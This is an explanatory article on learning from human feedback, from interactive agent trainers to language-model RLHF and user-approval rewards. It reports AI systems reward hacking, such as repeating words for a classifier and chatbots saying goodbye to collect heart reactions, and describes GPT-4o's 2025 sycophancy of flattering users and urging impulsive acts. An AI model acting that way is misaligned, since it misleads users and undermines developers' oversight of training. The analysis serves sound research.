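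Reusing signals doesn't clarify which action they refer to. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell to respond, so the program allowed for delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds. At 20 steps per second, it spread each signal over about 76 steps, although the throw may have depended on only a few of them. Assuming shorter delays, as Knox and Stone had suggested, worked less well.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after 10 minutes of practice. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine agents played better than their trainers. Several deep reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the game's own score had reached 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, even after days of training.

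The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images. It had neither a deep network nor stored signals, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Why the result doesn't extend to long training

Warnell and colleagues point out that Christiano and colleagues' method needed about 10 million steps in a simulator, which is impractical for a physical robot. Fifteen minutes of Bowling is only about 18,000 steps. But Bowling is unusually well suited to a live trainer. A throw takes a few seconds, its result is obvious, and the next one starts from much the same position, so the trainer sees many complete attempts at one short problem. The agent can choose the action with the highest predicted feedback because the trainer has already seen how the throw turned out.

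The Atari agents of 2017 trained for 50 million steps, and fifteen minutes would have covered less than 0.04% of them. A trainer who watched everything and responded once every 25 steps would have had to send two million signals. Reusing the signals from the first fifteen minutes doesn't solve this problem, because they all concern a beginner's play, as the early comparisons in Pong did.

Warnell and colleagues tested Deep TAMER only on Bowling, partly because human feedback is expensive to collect. In the GUIDE experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a later version of Deep TAMER as a baseline. It performed about as well as other methods on Bowling but much worse on two games that involve searching a maze.

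### GUIDE: a continuous score from 50 people

Long training continues after the trainer leaves, so the agent needs another source of reward. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) had the agent learn separately from human feedback and from the task's own reward, and gradually reduced the influence of the human feedback to zero. The trainer then only needs to help at the start, but the task's reward must be good enough to guide the rest of the training. The paper's main tests used programs in place of human trainers.

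*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a model to take over from the person. Fifty people who knew nothing about the algorithm guided agents in three games: a version of Bowling; Find Treasure, in which the agent searches a maze it can only partly see; and Hide-and-Seek, in which it chases an opponent through a maze.

People gave feedback by moving the mouse over a window, and the cursor's position set a score between −1 and 1 at every step. This avoids gaps in the feedback, but if someone stops paying attention, the program presumably keeps recording the score where they left the mouse. To match scores to actions, the researchers assumed a fixed delay of 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in the other games, based on tests they ran on themselves.

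GUIDE adds the person's score to the game's reward. In Find Treasure, the game gives 10 for reaching the treasure and −1 for each step, so a step that the person scores at 0.6 earns −0.4 in total. The agent adds up these rewards with a discount factor of 0.99, a value that had worked badly with human reward alone in most of Knox and Stone's experiments. The step penalty probably helps here, because no score can exceed 1, so even constant praise can't make wandering around the maze worth more than zero.

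While the person guides the agent, a second network learns by regression to predict the person's scores from the agent's observations and actions. After 10 minutes the person leaves, and the network's predictions replace the scores for another 10 minutes.

All the methods performed about equally well on Bowling. On the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same algorithm trained on the game's reward alone. Averaged over all 50 people, it was also up to 40 percentage points higher than the updated Deep TAMER's. Some of that gap may be due to the game's reward, which Deep TAMER didn't use. How much the regression model helped is also unclear, because the researchers show examples of its predictions but report no test in which agents continued without it.

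The agents' performance depended on the trainer. The researchers gave each trainer six short tests of abilities such as reaction time and mentally rotating shapes, and the 15 people with the best results trained better agents on average. The paper reports a correlation of 7.522 between test results and agents' performance, which must be an error because correlations can't exceed 1. The strength of the relationship is therefore uncertain.

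### Turning the same scores into comparisons

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reused the recordings of these 50 people and changed only the training after the person leaves. GUIDE's regression model tries to reproduce the scores, while Pref-GUIDE converts the scores into comparisons and fits a reward model to those comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. Nobody made any new judgments, so if Pref-GUIDE does better, the reason can't be that people find comparing easier than scoring.

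Ji and Chen expected people's standards to change during a session. For instance, people might reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the goal. To check, they arranged the recorded behaviour by visual similarity and found that similar moments often had very different scores, as did some nearly identical moments at least 100 steps apart. This is good evidence of inconsistency but weaker evidence of a changing standard, because lapses of attention or variable reaction times would produce the same pattern.

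Each sample in the recordings consists of three consecutive images, the agent's actions and one score. Pref-GUIDE takes a window of 10 consecutive samples, which covers 5 seconds, and assumes that the person's standard stays roughly constant for that long. It then compares all 45 pairs of samples in the window. The sample with the higher score counts as preferred, but if the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), the pair counts as a tie.

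As a made-up example, suppose an agent in Find Treasure behaves in exactly the same way for 5 seconds in minute 2 and again in minute 8. In between, the person has become stricter by 0.5:

| Samples | What the agent does | Scores in minute 2 | Scores in minute 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Wanders near the start | 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 | −0.32, −0.30, −0.28, −0.26 |
| 5 to 7 | Enters a new passage | 0.40, 0.42, 0.45 | −0.10, −0.08, −0.05 |
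| 8 to 10 | Heads for the treasure | 0.68, 0.70, 0.74 | 0.18, 0.20, 0.24 |

Scores within each row differ by less than 0.1, so the four wandering samples produce 6 ties and the other two groups 3 each, for a total of 12. In the remaining 33 pairs, the sample from the lower row of the table is preferred. Minute 8 gives the same 45 labels, because the change in standard cancels out. But the regression model is trained to score heading for the treasure in minute 8 about the same as wandering in minute 2.

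Each window starts one sample after the previous one, so most pairs appear several times. A 10-minute session has 1,200 samples and 1,191 windows, which produce 53,595 labels but only 10,755 different pairs, all from the same 1,200 scores. The conversion produces many more training examples without adding any information about what the person thinks.

Converting scores to comparisons also discards some information. Entering the passage scores about 0.2 higher than wandering, and heading for the treasure scores about 0.5 higher than wandering, but both become a simple win. No pair connects moments more than 4.5 seconds apart. If the agent wanders throughout one window and heads for the treasure throughout another, both windows may contain only ties, so the model has to learn which behaviour is better from windows in which the agent's behaviour changes. A wrong assumption about the person's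 reaction time does the most harm in those windows, because it attaches scores to the behaviour just before or after the one the person meant.

### Combining 50 people's judgments

Ji and Chen tested two versions of Pref-GUIDE. One trains each agent on a reward model fitted to a single person's pairs. The other has everyone's reward models vote on each pair. A model's vote is 1 if it predicts a higher reward for the first sample, 0 if it predicts a higher reward for the second, and 0.5 if the predictions are very close. If 30 of the 50 models vote 1, 10 vote 0 and 10 vote 0.5, the pair's label is (30 + 5)/50 = 0.7. The program then fits a final reward model to these averaged labels.

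After the human phase, agents trained for another 15 minutes on Bowling and 50 minutes on the other games. The researchers reported results separately for the 15 people who had done best on the ability tests and for all 50. They also trained agents on a reward written by experts for the two maze games, based on exploration and distance to the target:

| Game | Single-person pairs compared with GUIDE's regression | Voting compared with the expert-written reward |
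|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Better for the top 15 | No expert-written reward |
| Find Treasure | Better for the top 15, slightly worse for all 50 | Better |
| Hide-and-Seek | Better for the top 15 | Better |

Voting gave the best results of the three methods in every game, and it worked about equally well for the top 15 and for all 50.

### How much came from pairing and how much from voting

Comparing single-person pairs with regression is the cleanest test of pairing, because both use the same person's scores. Pairing helped in all three games when the scores came from the top 15 people, but it did slightly worse than regression on Find Treasure when they came from all 50. This suggests that pairing can't make up for poor feedback. If someone moves the mouse carelessly, their scores within a 5-second window may be mostly noise, and turning them into wins and losses doesn't remove it.

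Two further tests, with the top 15 only, help explain why pairing worked. Performance dropped noticeably when the program paired samples from anywhere in the session instead of within short windows. This is better evidence for changing standards than the visual comparison of similar moments, because such changes would corrupt pairs from distant moments. Performance also dropped when the program treated tiny differences in score as real preferences.

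These tests support judging behaviour against what happened just before or after it, but they don't show that the scores have to be reduced to wins and losses. Ji and Chen didn't try subtracting the average score of each window from the scores in it and fitting a regression model to the results. That method would remove slow changes in the person's standard while keeping the size of the differences.

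The advantage of voting over GUIDE is harder to interpret, because a voting model uses feedback from 50 people, while each GUIDE model uses feedback from only one. Ji and Chen partly addressed this by fitting one reward model directly to everyone's pooled pairs. On Bowling, the pooled model did better than voting, so extra data may explain the whole gain there. On the two maze games, voting did better, which suggests that it helped resolve conflicts between people. Averaging the votes also worked better than using only the majority's choice, probably because a majority vote turns averages of 0.52 and 0.98 into the same label.

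But voting doesn't require converting scores into pairs. Fifty of GUIDE's regression models could also vote, each for the sample it scores higher. Ji and Chen didn't test this, so we can't tell how much of the result they could have achieved without the conversion.

The researchers also found that the 15 people with the lowest test results, who made up 30% of the group, contributed 29% to 30% of the votes on the winning side, depending on the game. They take this as a sign that no group dominated. It also means that these people's models agreed with the consensus almost as often as anyone else's, so the models may have differed less in which behaviour they preferred than in how reliably they could guide an agent alone.

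Voting suits these games because everyone had the same goal. It would have suited Cobot's users less well, because they wanted different things.

### Ratings and live corrections in 2026

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) also collects absolute judgments but uses only their order. In its method, R4, people rate recorded clips one at a time, for example as bad, neutral or good. The algorithm draws one clip from each category, ranks the clips by predicted return and penalises the model when the ranking doesn't match the ratings. Unlike Pref-GUIDE, R4 can use ratings to compare clips from any two moments in a session.

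On six simulated robot tasks, the researchers compared R4 with three methods that learn from comparisons and with White and colleagues' rating method. R4 learned significantly faster than all four methods on three tasks and reached significantly higher returns on four tasks. Each method received the same number of answers, although a person has to watch two clips to make a comparison and only one to give a rating. A program gave these answers, so the experiment shows that ratings can train a reward model efficiently when they are consistent.

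Eight people then rated 100 clips for one or both of two robot tasks. They chose their own number of rating categories, which ranged from 4 to 12. R4 learned faster from their ratings and achieved higher returns than White and colleagues' method, but the researchers didn't also ask people for pairwise comparisons.

The researchers expected people's standards to change as the agent improves, so R4 can start with several categories for poor behaviour, merge them later and add new ones at the top. This keeps the scale useful, but it doesn't correct earlier ratings that the same person would no longer give. The experiments with changing categories used simulated raters, so they don't show how well the method handles changes in real people's standards.

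*OHP-RL* (2026) gets comparisons from live training without asking for scores. When a person steps in to correct a robot, the algorithm records the person's action as preferred and the action it replaced as rejected, then moves the policy towards the first and away from the second. Both actions are responses to the same situation, so the algorithm doesn't have to reconcile the comparison with an earlier standard. But the person has to know how to do the task, whereas most of Deep TAMER's trainers taught an agent to bowl better than they could themselves.

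## Language-model RLHF: disagreement, shifting behaviour and the cost of judging

After the 2017 experiment, OpenAI applied the same method to language models, with labelers reading pieces of writing instead of watching clips. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy.

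### What the labelers saw

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a happy or vividly descriptive style. They also trained it to summarise news articles and posts from the online forum Reddit. Labelers read a passage with four possible continuations or summaries and picked the best. Offering four meant that each reading of the passage yielded more information than a choice between two. The reward model gives every option a score, and the formula for the labeler's choice extends Bradley–Terry to four options:

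P(pick 1) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃ + e^r₄)

If one option scores 1 and the others score 0, the labeler should pick it 48% of the time.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) went back to comparing two options. Labelers read two summaries of a Reddit post without seeing the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post would miss. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The reward model learned only from which summary they preferred.

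For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 and the forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a program split each ranking into pairs. If a contractor ranked four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, then A beat B, C and D, B beat C and D, and C beat D. Four answers therefore gave six comparisons, and nine gave 36.

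The 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine answers contain less information than 36 separate judgments would. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half the 36 bits that 36 independent choices could carry. A ranking also can't include a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles can appear when someone compares the pairs one at a time, and they would warn the engineer that the judgments were unreliable.

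Splitting the rankings into pairs also led the reward model to overfit, meaning that it fitted its training data too closely to predict new judgments well. In a set of nine answers, each appears in eight pairs, so when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the model trained on the same answers repeatedly. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once.

### Why OpenAI stopped asking for ratings

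Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to rate text from 1 to 10, then switched to having them choose between four options. They give more detailed reasons than the 2017 paper did. Labelers found it hard to make fine numerical distinctions consistently. Two good labelers often used the scale differently, so their ratings needed adjusting before pooling. Ratings also tended to drift during training, as labelers got used to the changing quality of the model's text.

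Their remaining reason is that careless labelers are easier to detect when they choose between options than when they give ratings. OpenAI bought its labels from Scale AI, which had to detect freelancers who weren't doing the work properly. If most honest ratings are 7 or 8, someone who enters 7 every time without reading anything will nearly always be within a point of the expected answer. With a choice between four options, the same person would match the expected answer only about a quarter of the time.

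These observations come from people who tried both formats on the task itself, so they are better evidence for comparisons than anything in the 2017 paper. But Ziegler and colleagues give no figures for the drift or the inconsistency. They also concede that ratings can provide more information per label in the best case, and found on artificial tasks that comparisons were "almost as useful".

OpenAI still used ratings to evaluate its models. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. Their best model earned a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for human-written summaries. A comparison could not have shown how often a summary deserved a perfect score.

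### Both answers start from the same prompt

Language-model comparisons avoid one weakness of the 2017 comparisons, because two answers to the same prompt begin in the same state, while the clips almost never did. The shared prompt also helps with a habit that MacGlashan and colleagues found, in which people judge an action against what the learner usually does. A labeler's expectations of the model on a given prompt apply to both answers, so they cancel out.

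The reward model scores only complete answers, giving each a single number. Stiennon and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, so the final reward counts as fully for the first word as for the last. Each training episode ends when the answer is complete, so the model can't keep collecting reward by going in circles the way Ho and colleagues' virtual dogs did.

A single number doesn't solve the credit assignment problem. If a long answer loses the comparison because it contains one false sentence, the label doesn't show that this sentence was the reason. The algorithm has to infer that from many other answers, as it did with clips.

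All three projects also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model strayed from the way it wrote before this training. If π is the probability that the current model gives to an answer, and ρ the probability that the original model gave to it, the quantity to maximise is

reward = r − β log(π/ρ)

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for their main models. An answer that has become 1,000 times as likely as before then loses 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.35.

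Other developers adopted the method because of its results. Labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### How often labelers agree

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues' labelers on 72%. Guessing would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT's rate quite high for such a complex task, but it could arise in very different ways. Every comparison might split labelers by about 84 to 16, which would usually give the reward model a clear majority view to learn. Or labelers might all agree on about 45% of comparisons and be evenly divided on the rest, where there would be no majority view to learn.

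The rate also can't show whether labelers hold different views or are individually inconsistent. To find out, an engineer would have to give the same person the same comparison twice, as Yu and colleagues did with their robot clips. The distinction matters because collecting more labels averages out random errors but doesn't reconcile people who want different things.

Some of the disagreement seems to be error. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer from three labelers instead of one person's answer, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons overall, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of that increase may come from researchers giving way to a colleague.

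*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a better test of discussion because it measured agreement with people who had not taken part. Experienced researchers judged proposals for AI safety research. Before discussion, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence matched those of outsiders 59% of the time before discussion and 68% after. But across all levels of confidence, agreement after discussion was 49%, slightly lower than before. Discussion may help people recognise which of their judgments are sound, but there is no sign that it improves judgments in general.

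Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. More careful reading or better information could settle these. Two other kinds of disagreement would remain however the proposals were presented. Different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise accounted for 23% of cases, and giving different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility accounted for 21%.

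### What one reward model does with disagreement

Suppose 60% of labelers always prefer a formal answer and 40% always prefer a casual one. The reward model will score formal answers higher by log(60/40), or about 0.41. It would learn the same difference if every labeler were nearly indifferent and chose the formal answer 60% of the time.

The next stage of training greatly magnifies this lead. In Ziegler and colleagues' formula, the best possible policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β). If the original model wrote formal and casual answers equally often and β is 0.05, the best policy writes formal answers e^8.1, or about 3,300, times as often as casual ones. Real training stops short of the best policy but moves the model toward it. A large minority can therefore end up almost never getting the style it prefers, though this does little harm if everyone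 was nearly indifferent.

Ouyang and colleagues recognised that it may be wrong to align a model to the average preference, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group whose views should count for more. To save money, they had only one labeler judge most comparisons, so they couldn't identify the prompts on which people disagreed. They suggested models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, which would be a partial return to Cobot's separate policies.

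OpenAI's researchers tested whether their reward model had learned the tastes of particular individuals. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of choices by the group they hadn't seen, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The small gap suggests that replacing one labeler with another would make little difference. It is much weaker evidence that the models would predict the public's choices, since the labelers were contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and OpenAI had chosen them partly because they agreed with its researchers.

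### Old comparisons and new answers

Comparisons help when a labeler's standard changes, but not when the reward model's training data go out of date. Suppose labelers compare summaries of 20 to 40 words and usually prefer the longer one because it leaves less out. The reward model learns that longer is better. As the language model trains, it starts writing 100-word summaries full of repetition. Labelers would reject these, but the reward model was never trained on a summary that was too long and may give them its highest scores. The agent that learned to play endless rallies in Pong exploited the same kind of gap in its reward model's training data.

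Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect by training a series of models against one early reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for straying from the model they started with. Labelers compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. A little training improved the summaries, but with more training their quality fell while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

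In one test without the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a language model using a classifier trained to recognise positive product reviews. The model stopped writing sentences and produced strings of words such as "easily easily easily". The penalty limits the damage by keeping the model close to the kind of text on which the reward function works, but it also limits how much the model can improve.

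The alternative is to keep collecting labels on what the model currently writes. Ziegler and colleagues tried this and compared it with collecting the same number of labels in advance:

| Task | Labels | How often people preferred the model trained with online labels |
|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
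| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

Online labels made no real difference to style but seem to have helped with summaries, though each result comes from a single training run and runs varied widely. On Reddit, a model trained with 60,000 online labels lost by 60% to 40% to one trained with half as many, so a gap of this size could be mostly luck.

OpenAI nevertheless gave up fully online labeling because it was hard to run. Labels had to come back quickly, and a fault in any part of the system stopped everything. By the time Scale AI noticed that a labeler was doing poor work, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. Stiennon and colleagues instead alternated between sending out large batches of comparisons and retraining the models on everything collected so far. Ouyang and colleagues' method allowed the same alternation, but most of their comparisons were between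 answers from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains the language model directly on stored comparisons, without a separate reward model and without generating new answers during training. In its experiments, the method matched or improved on standard RLHF in summarising and in single replies to users. This suggests that training doesn't always need newly generated answers. The experiments didn't test whether fresh human judgments help, because the standard method also learned its reward from comparisons collected beforehand.

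### The time it takes to read

In 2017, labelers needed 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips. Stiennon and colleagues report spending thousands of hours collecting about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. Even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison, for summaries of fewer than 50 tokens. At that rate, the 5,500 comparisons for one Atari game would have taken about 170 hours instead of five.

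Labelers with a lot to read have a reason to look for shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues' summarising models learned mostly to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source, copied without any model, to the models' summaries.

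The researchers think some labelers looked for copied text as a quick way to check that a summary was accurate. The labelers' instructions penalised inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Another explanation is that labelers judged carefully and chose copied summaries because they were more accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries for each source and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. Before training, six of the model's 30 summaries were accurate for each source. But a preference for accuracy would not explain why labelers also ranked copied text above summaries written by people, unless those were often inaccurate too.

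The next project gives some idea of how much better labeling can be. Stiennon and colleagues used the same collection of Reddit posts, but they paid by the hour, trained labelers on examples with feedback, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed those who did worst. Because one project offered four options and the other two, the table also shows how far each rate lies between chance (0%) and perfect agreement (100%):

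| | Agreement in 2019 (four options) | Agreement in 2020 (two options) | From chance to perfect, 2019 | From chance to perfect, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 73% | 48% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% | 77% | 17% | 54% |

By this measure, researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, so the judgments were probably about equally hard. Labelers agreed with the researchers much more in 2020. The two projects also used different language models and instructions, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from giving people more time. A direct test would have people judge the same pairs under different time limits.

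Length is another easy thing to notice. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small improvements to summaries, then checked whether other people and the reward model preferred the improved versions:

| | All improvements | Improvements that shortened the summary |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.1% | 76.4% |
| Reward model | 82.8% | 62.6% |

People were somewhat less likely to recognise an improvement that made the summary shorter. This may be a slight bias towards length, or those edits may have been harder to judge. The reward model did nearly as well as people overall but much worse on the shorter versions. It seems to have learned and exaggerated people's mild preference for length. Training then strengthens the effect, because it pushes the language model towards whatever earns the most reward.

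Labelers' preferences about tone can spread to the model in the same way. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, noncommittal answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they told labelers to reward humility about what the model knew, and labelers then tended to favour any answer that hedged.

### Tasks that need no human judge

For some tasks, a program can replace the labeler. It can run code against tests or check a mathematical answer, and reward the model for being right. This scalar reward avoids the main drawback of human scoring because the program's standard doesn't change over time.

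Baig and colleagues note that most efforts to automate research focus on fields with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software engineering. Evaluators judge open-ended work using either expert comparisons or rubrics, which are written lists of what a good answer should contain. Developers can also turn rubrics into training rewards. Scoring with a rubric still requires absolute judgments, but each one is narrow ("Does the answer mention the side effects?"), so a person's standard is less likely to drift.

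Human comparisons are still needed where there is no reliable check and experts can't write down everything that matters. Baig and colleagues give the examples of forecasting the risks of future AI systems and finding out whether a model is being deceptive. Developers also still collect human comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers, such as those in the 2025 *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset. Neither source shows how much of a current assistant's training depends on people, programs or rubrics.

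### AI judges

A language model can also make the comparisons. It costs little and can judge as many pairs as an engineer wants without tiring. This often works when the criteria are clear, although the models Tripathi and colleagues tested were easily swayed by an assertive tone when comparing answers side by side.

*TASTE* tests AI judges on work that takes a lot of expert time to evaluate. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals for 45 questions, and four from a group of ten safety researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. Each researcher spent about six minutes per proposal alone and four more discussing it with a partner, for a total of roughly 90 hours. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals, which works out to about one hour of expert time per pair.

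Baig and colleagues derived these 92 preferences from the scores, not from direct comparisons, just as Ji and Chen derived preferences from mouse movements. They kept a pair only if a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least 2 points apart. For proposals answering the same question, requiring this gap raised agreement with other researchers from 68% to 83% among confident judgments after discussion, but left fewer than 20 pairs. The scores also let them pair proposals that answered different questions, which researchers had not judged side by side.

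The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. They took each proposal's score at random from one of the two researchers who had judged it but hadn't discussed it with the person whose preference was being tested. A more common measure, which uses only pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

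With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was only just better than chance and almost all the others were indistinguishable from chance. More capable models did not necessarily do better, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance despite being among the best on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the models' errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions to disregard this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs that shared a question rose by 17 points.

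Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same setup, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Asking such a judge again would produce the same mistake, whereas people with different blind spots can partly correct one another.

Fable 5 did only slightly better when it compared proposals than when it scored them one at a time. With more time to reason, it chose the preferred proposal in 60% of comparisons, up from 48%, and its scores put the preferred proposal first in 58% of pairs, up from 46%. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* argued that people had too little time, at about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used too few tokens. If so, the test may understate how well both can judge proposals.

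AI judges can currently replace people for simple comparisons, but not for those that require expertise. Even for simple comparisons, someone still has to collect human judgments to check whether the AI judge is right.

### What recorded answers made possible

Written answers, like recorded clips, involve no reaction time to correct for, and other people can judge the same answers. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five labelers each. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool, which let them identify labelers with unusual judgments and show those labelers where they differed. Nobody could have checked User M's opinion of a roll call this way, because the conversation that made the roll call welcome or annoying was over.

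People who judge records may have no way to stop training when it goes wrong, a problem that live trainers didn't face. During one of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the language model learned to write whatever labelers liked least. Their instructions were to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and soon the model wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The sign of the penalty was also reversed, which kept the writing fluent. Labelers kept judging the output as instructed, which made the model worse, and the researchers were asleep until training had finished. They later suggested giving every labeler a way to stop the process, like the cord that workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull.

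## Thumbs-up as reward: user approval and flattery in 2024 to 2026

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later the company decided the new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

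The update included a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-up is the kind of feedback Cobot received in 2000, where a user voluntarily rates one piece of behaviour as good.

### What OpenAI said about the cause

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations and how recent its data were. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI said user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. Memory had also made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

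Adding one reward can weaken the effect of another. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the thumbs reward has 10% of the total weight, the candid answer leads by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. At 40%, it trails by 0.2 points, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither reward has changed.

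OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions thumbs data as an established part of how the company shaped its models before April. It attributes the failure to focusing "too much on short-term feedback". Neither post reports a version trained without the new signal, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's tests before releasing a model did not specifically measure sycophancy, and the results mostly looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released it on the strength of the users' response despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

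Trials of this kind measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The ratings were a poor check here, because a model trained to earn a thumbs-up should get more of them even if its answers are no better. The side-by-side preferences are pairwise comparisons, and OpenAI doesn't mention any warning from those either. A user who enjoys a flattering answer may well choose it over a candid one.

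The company promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users seem happy. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These measures rely on the opinion of someone other than the user, or on the user's later opinion.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta has published a much more detailed account of training on user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji ("love" reaction) that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. They chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

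Only about 0.1% of answers receive a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether an answer would get one. They labelled every answer without a heart as a negative example, even if the user was satisfied but gave no feedback. Satisfied users who gave no feedback had already caused trouble for Cobot.

The reward model predicted users' behaviour well. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had already tried on users, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. Han and colleagues then trained three new versions. All three used one reward for helpfulness and one for safety, both learned from comparisons by paid annotators, and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

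| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts received, compared with no weight | – | 9.7% more | 28% more |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%.

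The last row shows reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and answers containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it repeated its farewell turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

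This is a credit assignment problem, since a user who gives a heart may be rating the whole conversation and not just the last message. Comparing two answers to the same message should help, because the warm feeling at the end of a pleasant chat applies to both answers, and few people would choose an answer that says goodbye in the middle of a conversation.

Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They took an existing set of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad according to whether it had won. The model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. The loss is probably larger with real heart reactions. In the test, each label came from a choice between two answers to the same message,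 so an answer couldn't be labelled good just because it came at the end of a pleasant conversation.

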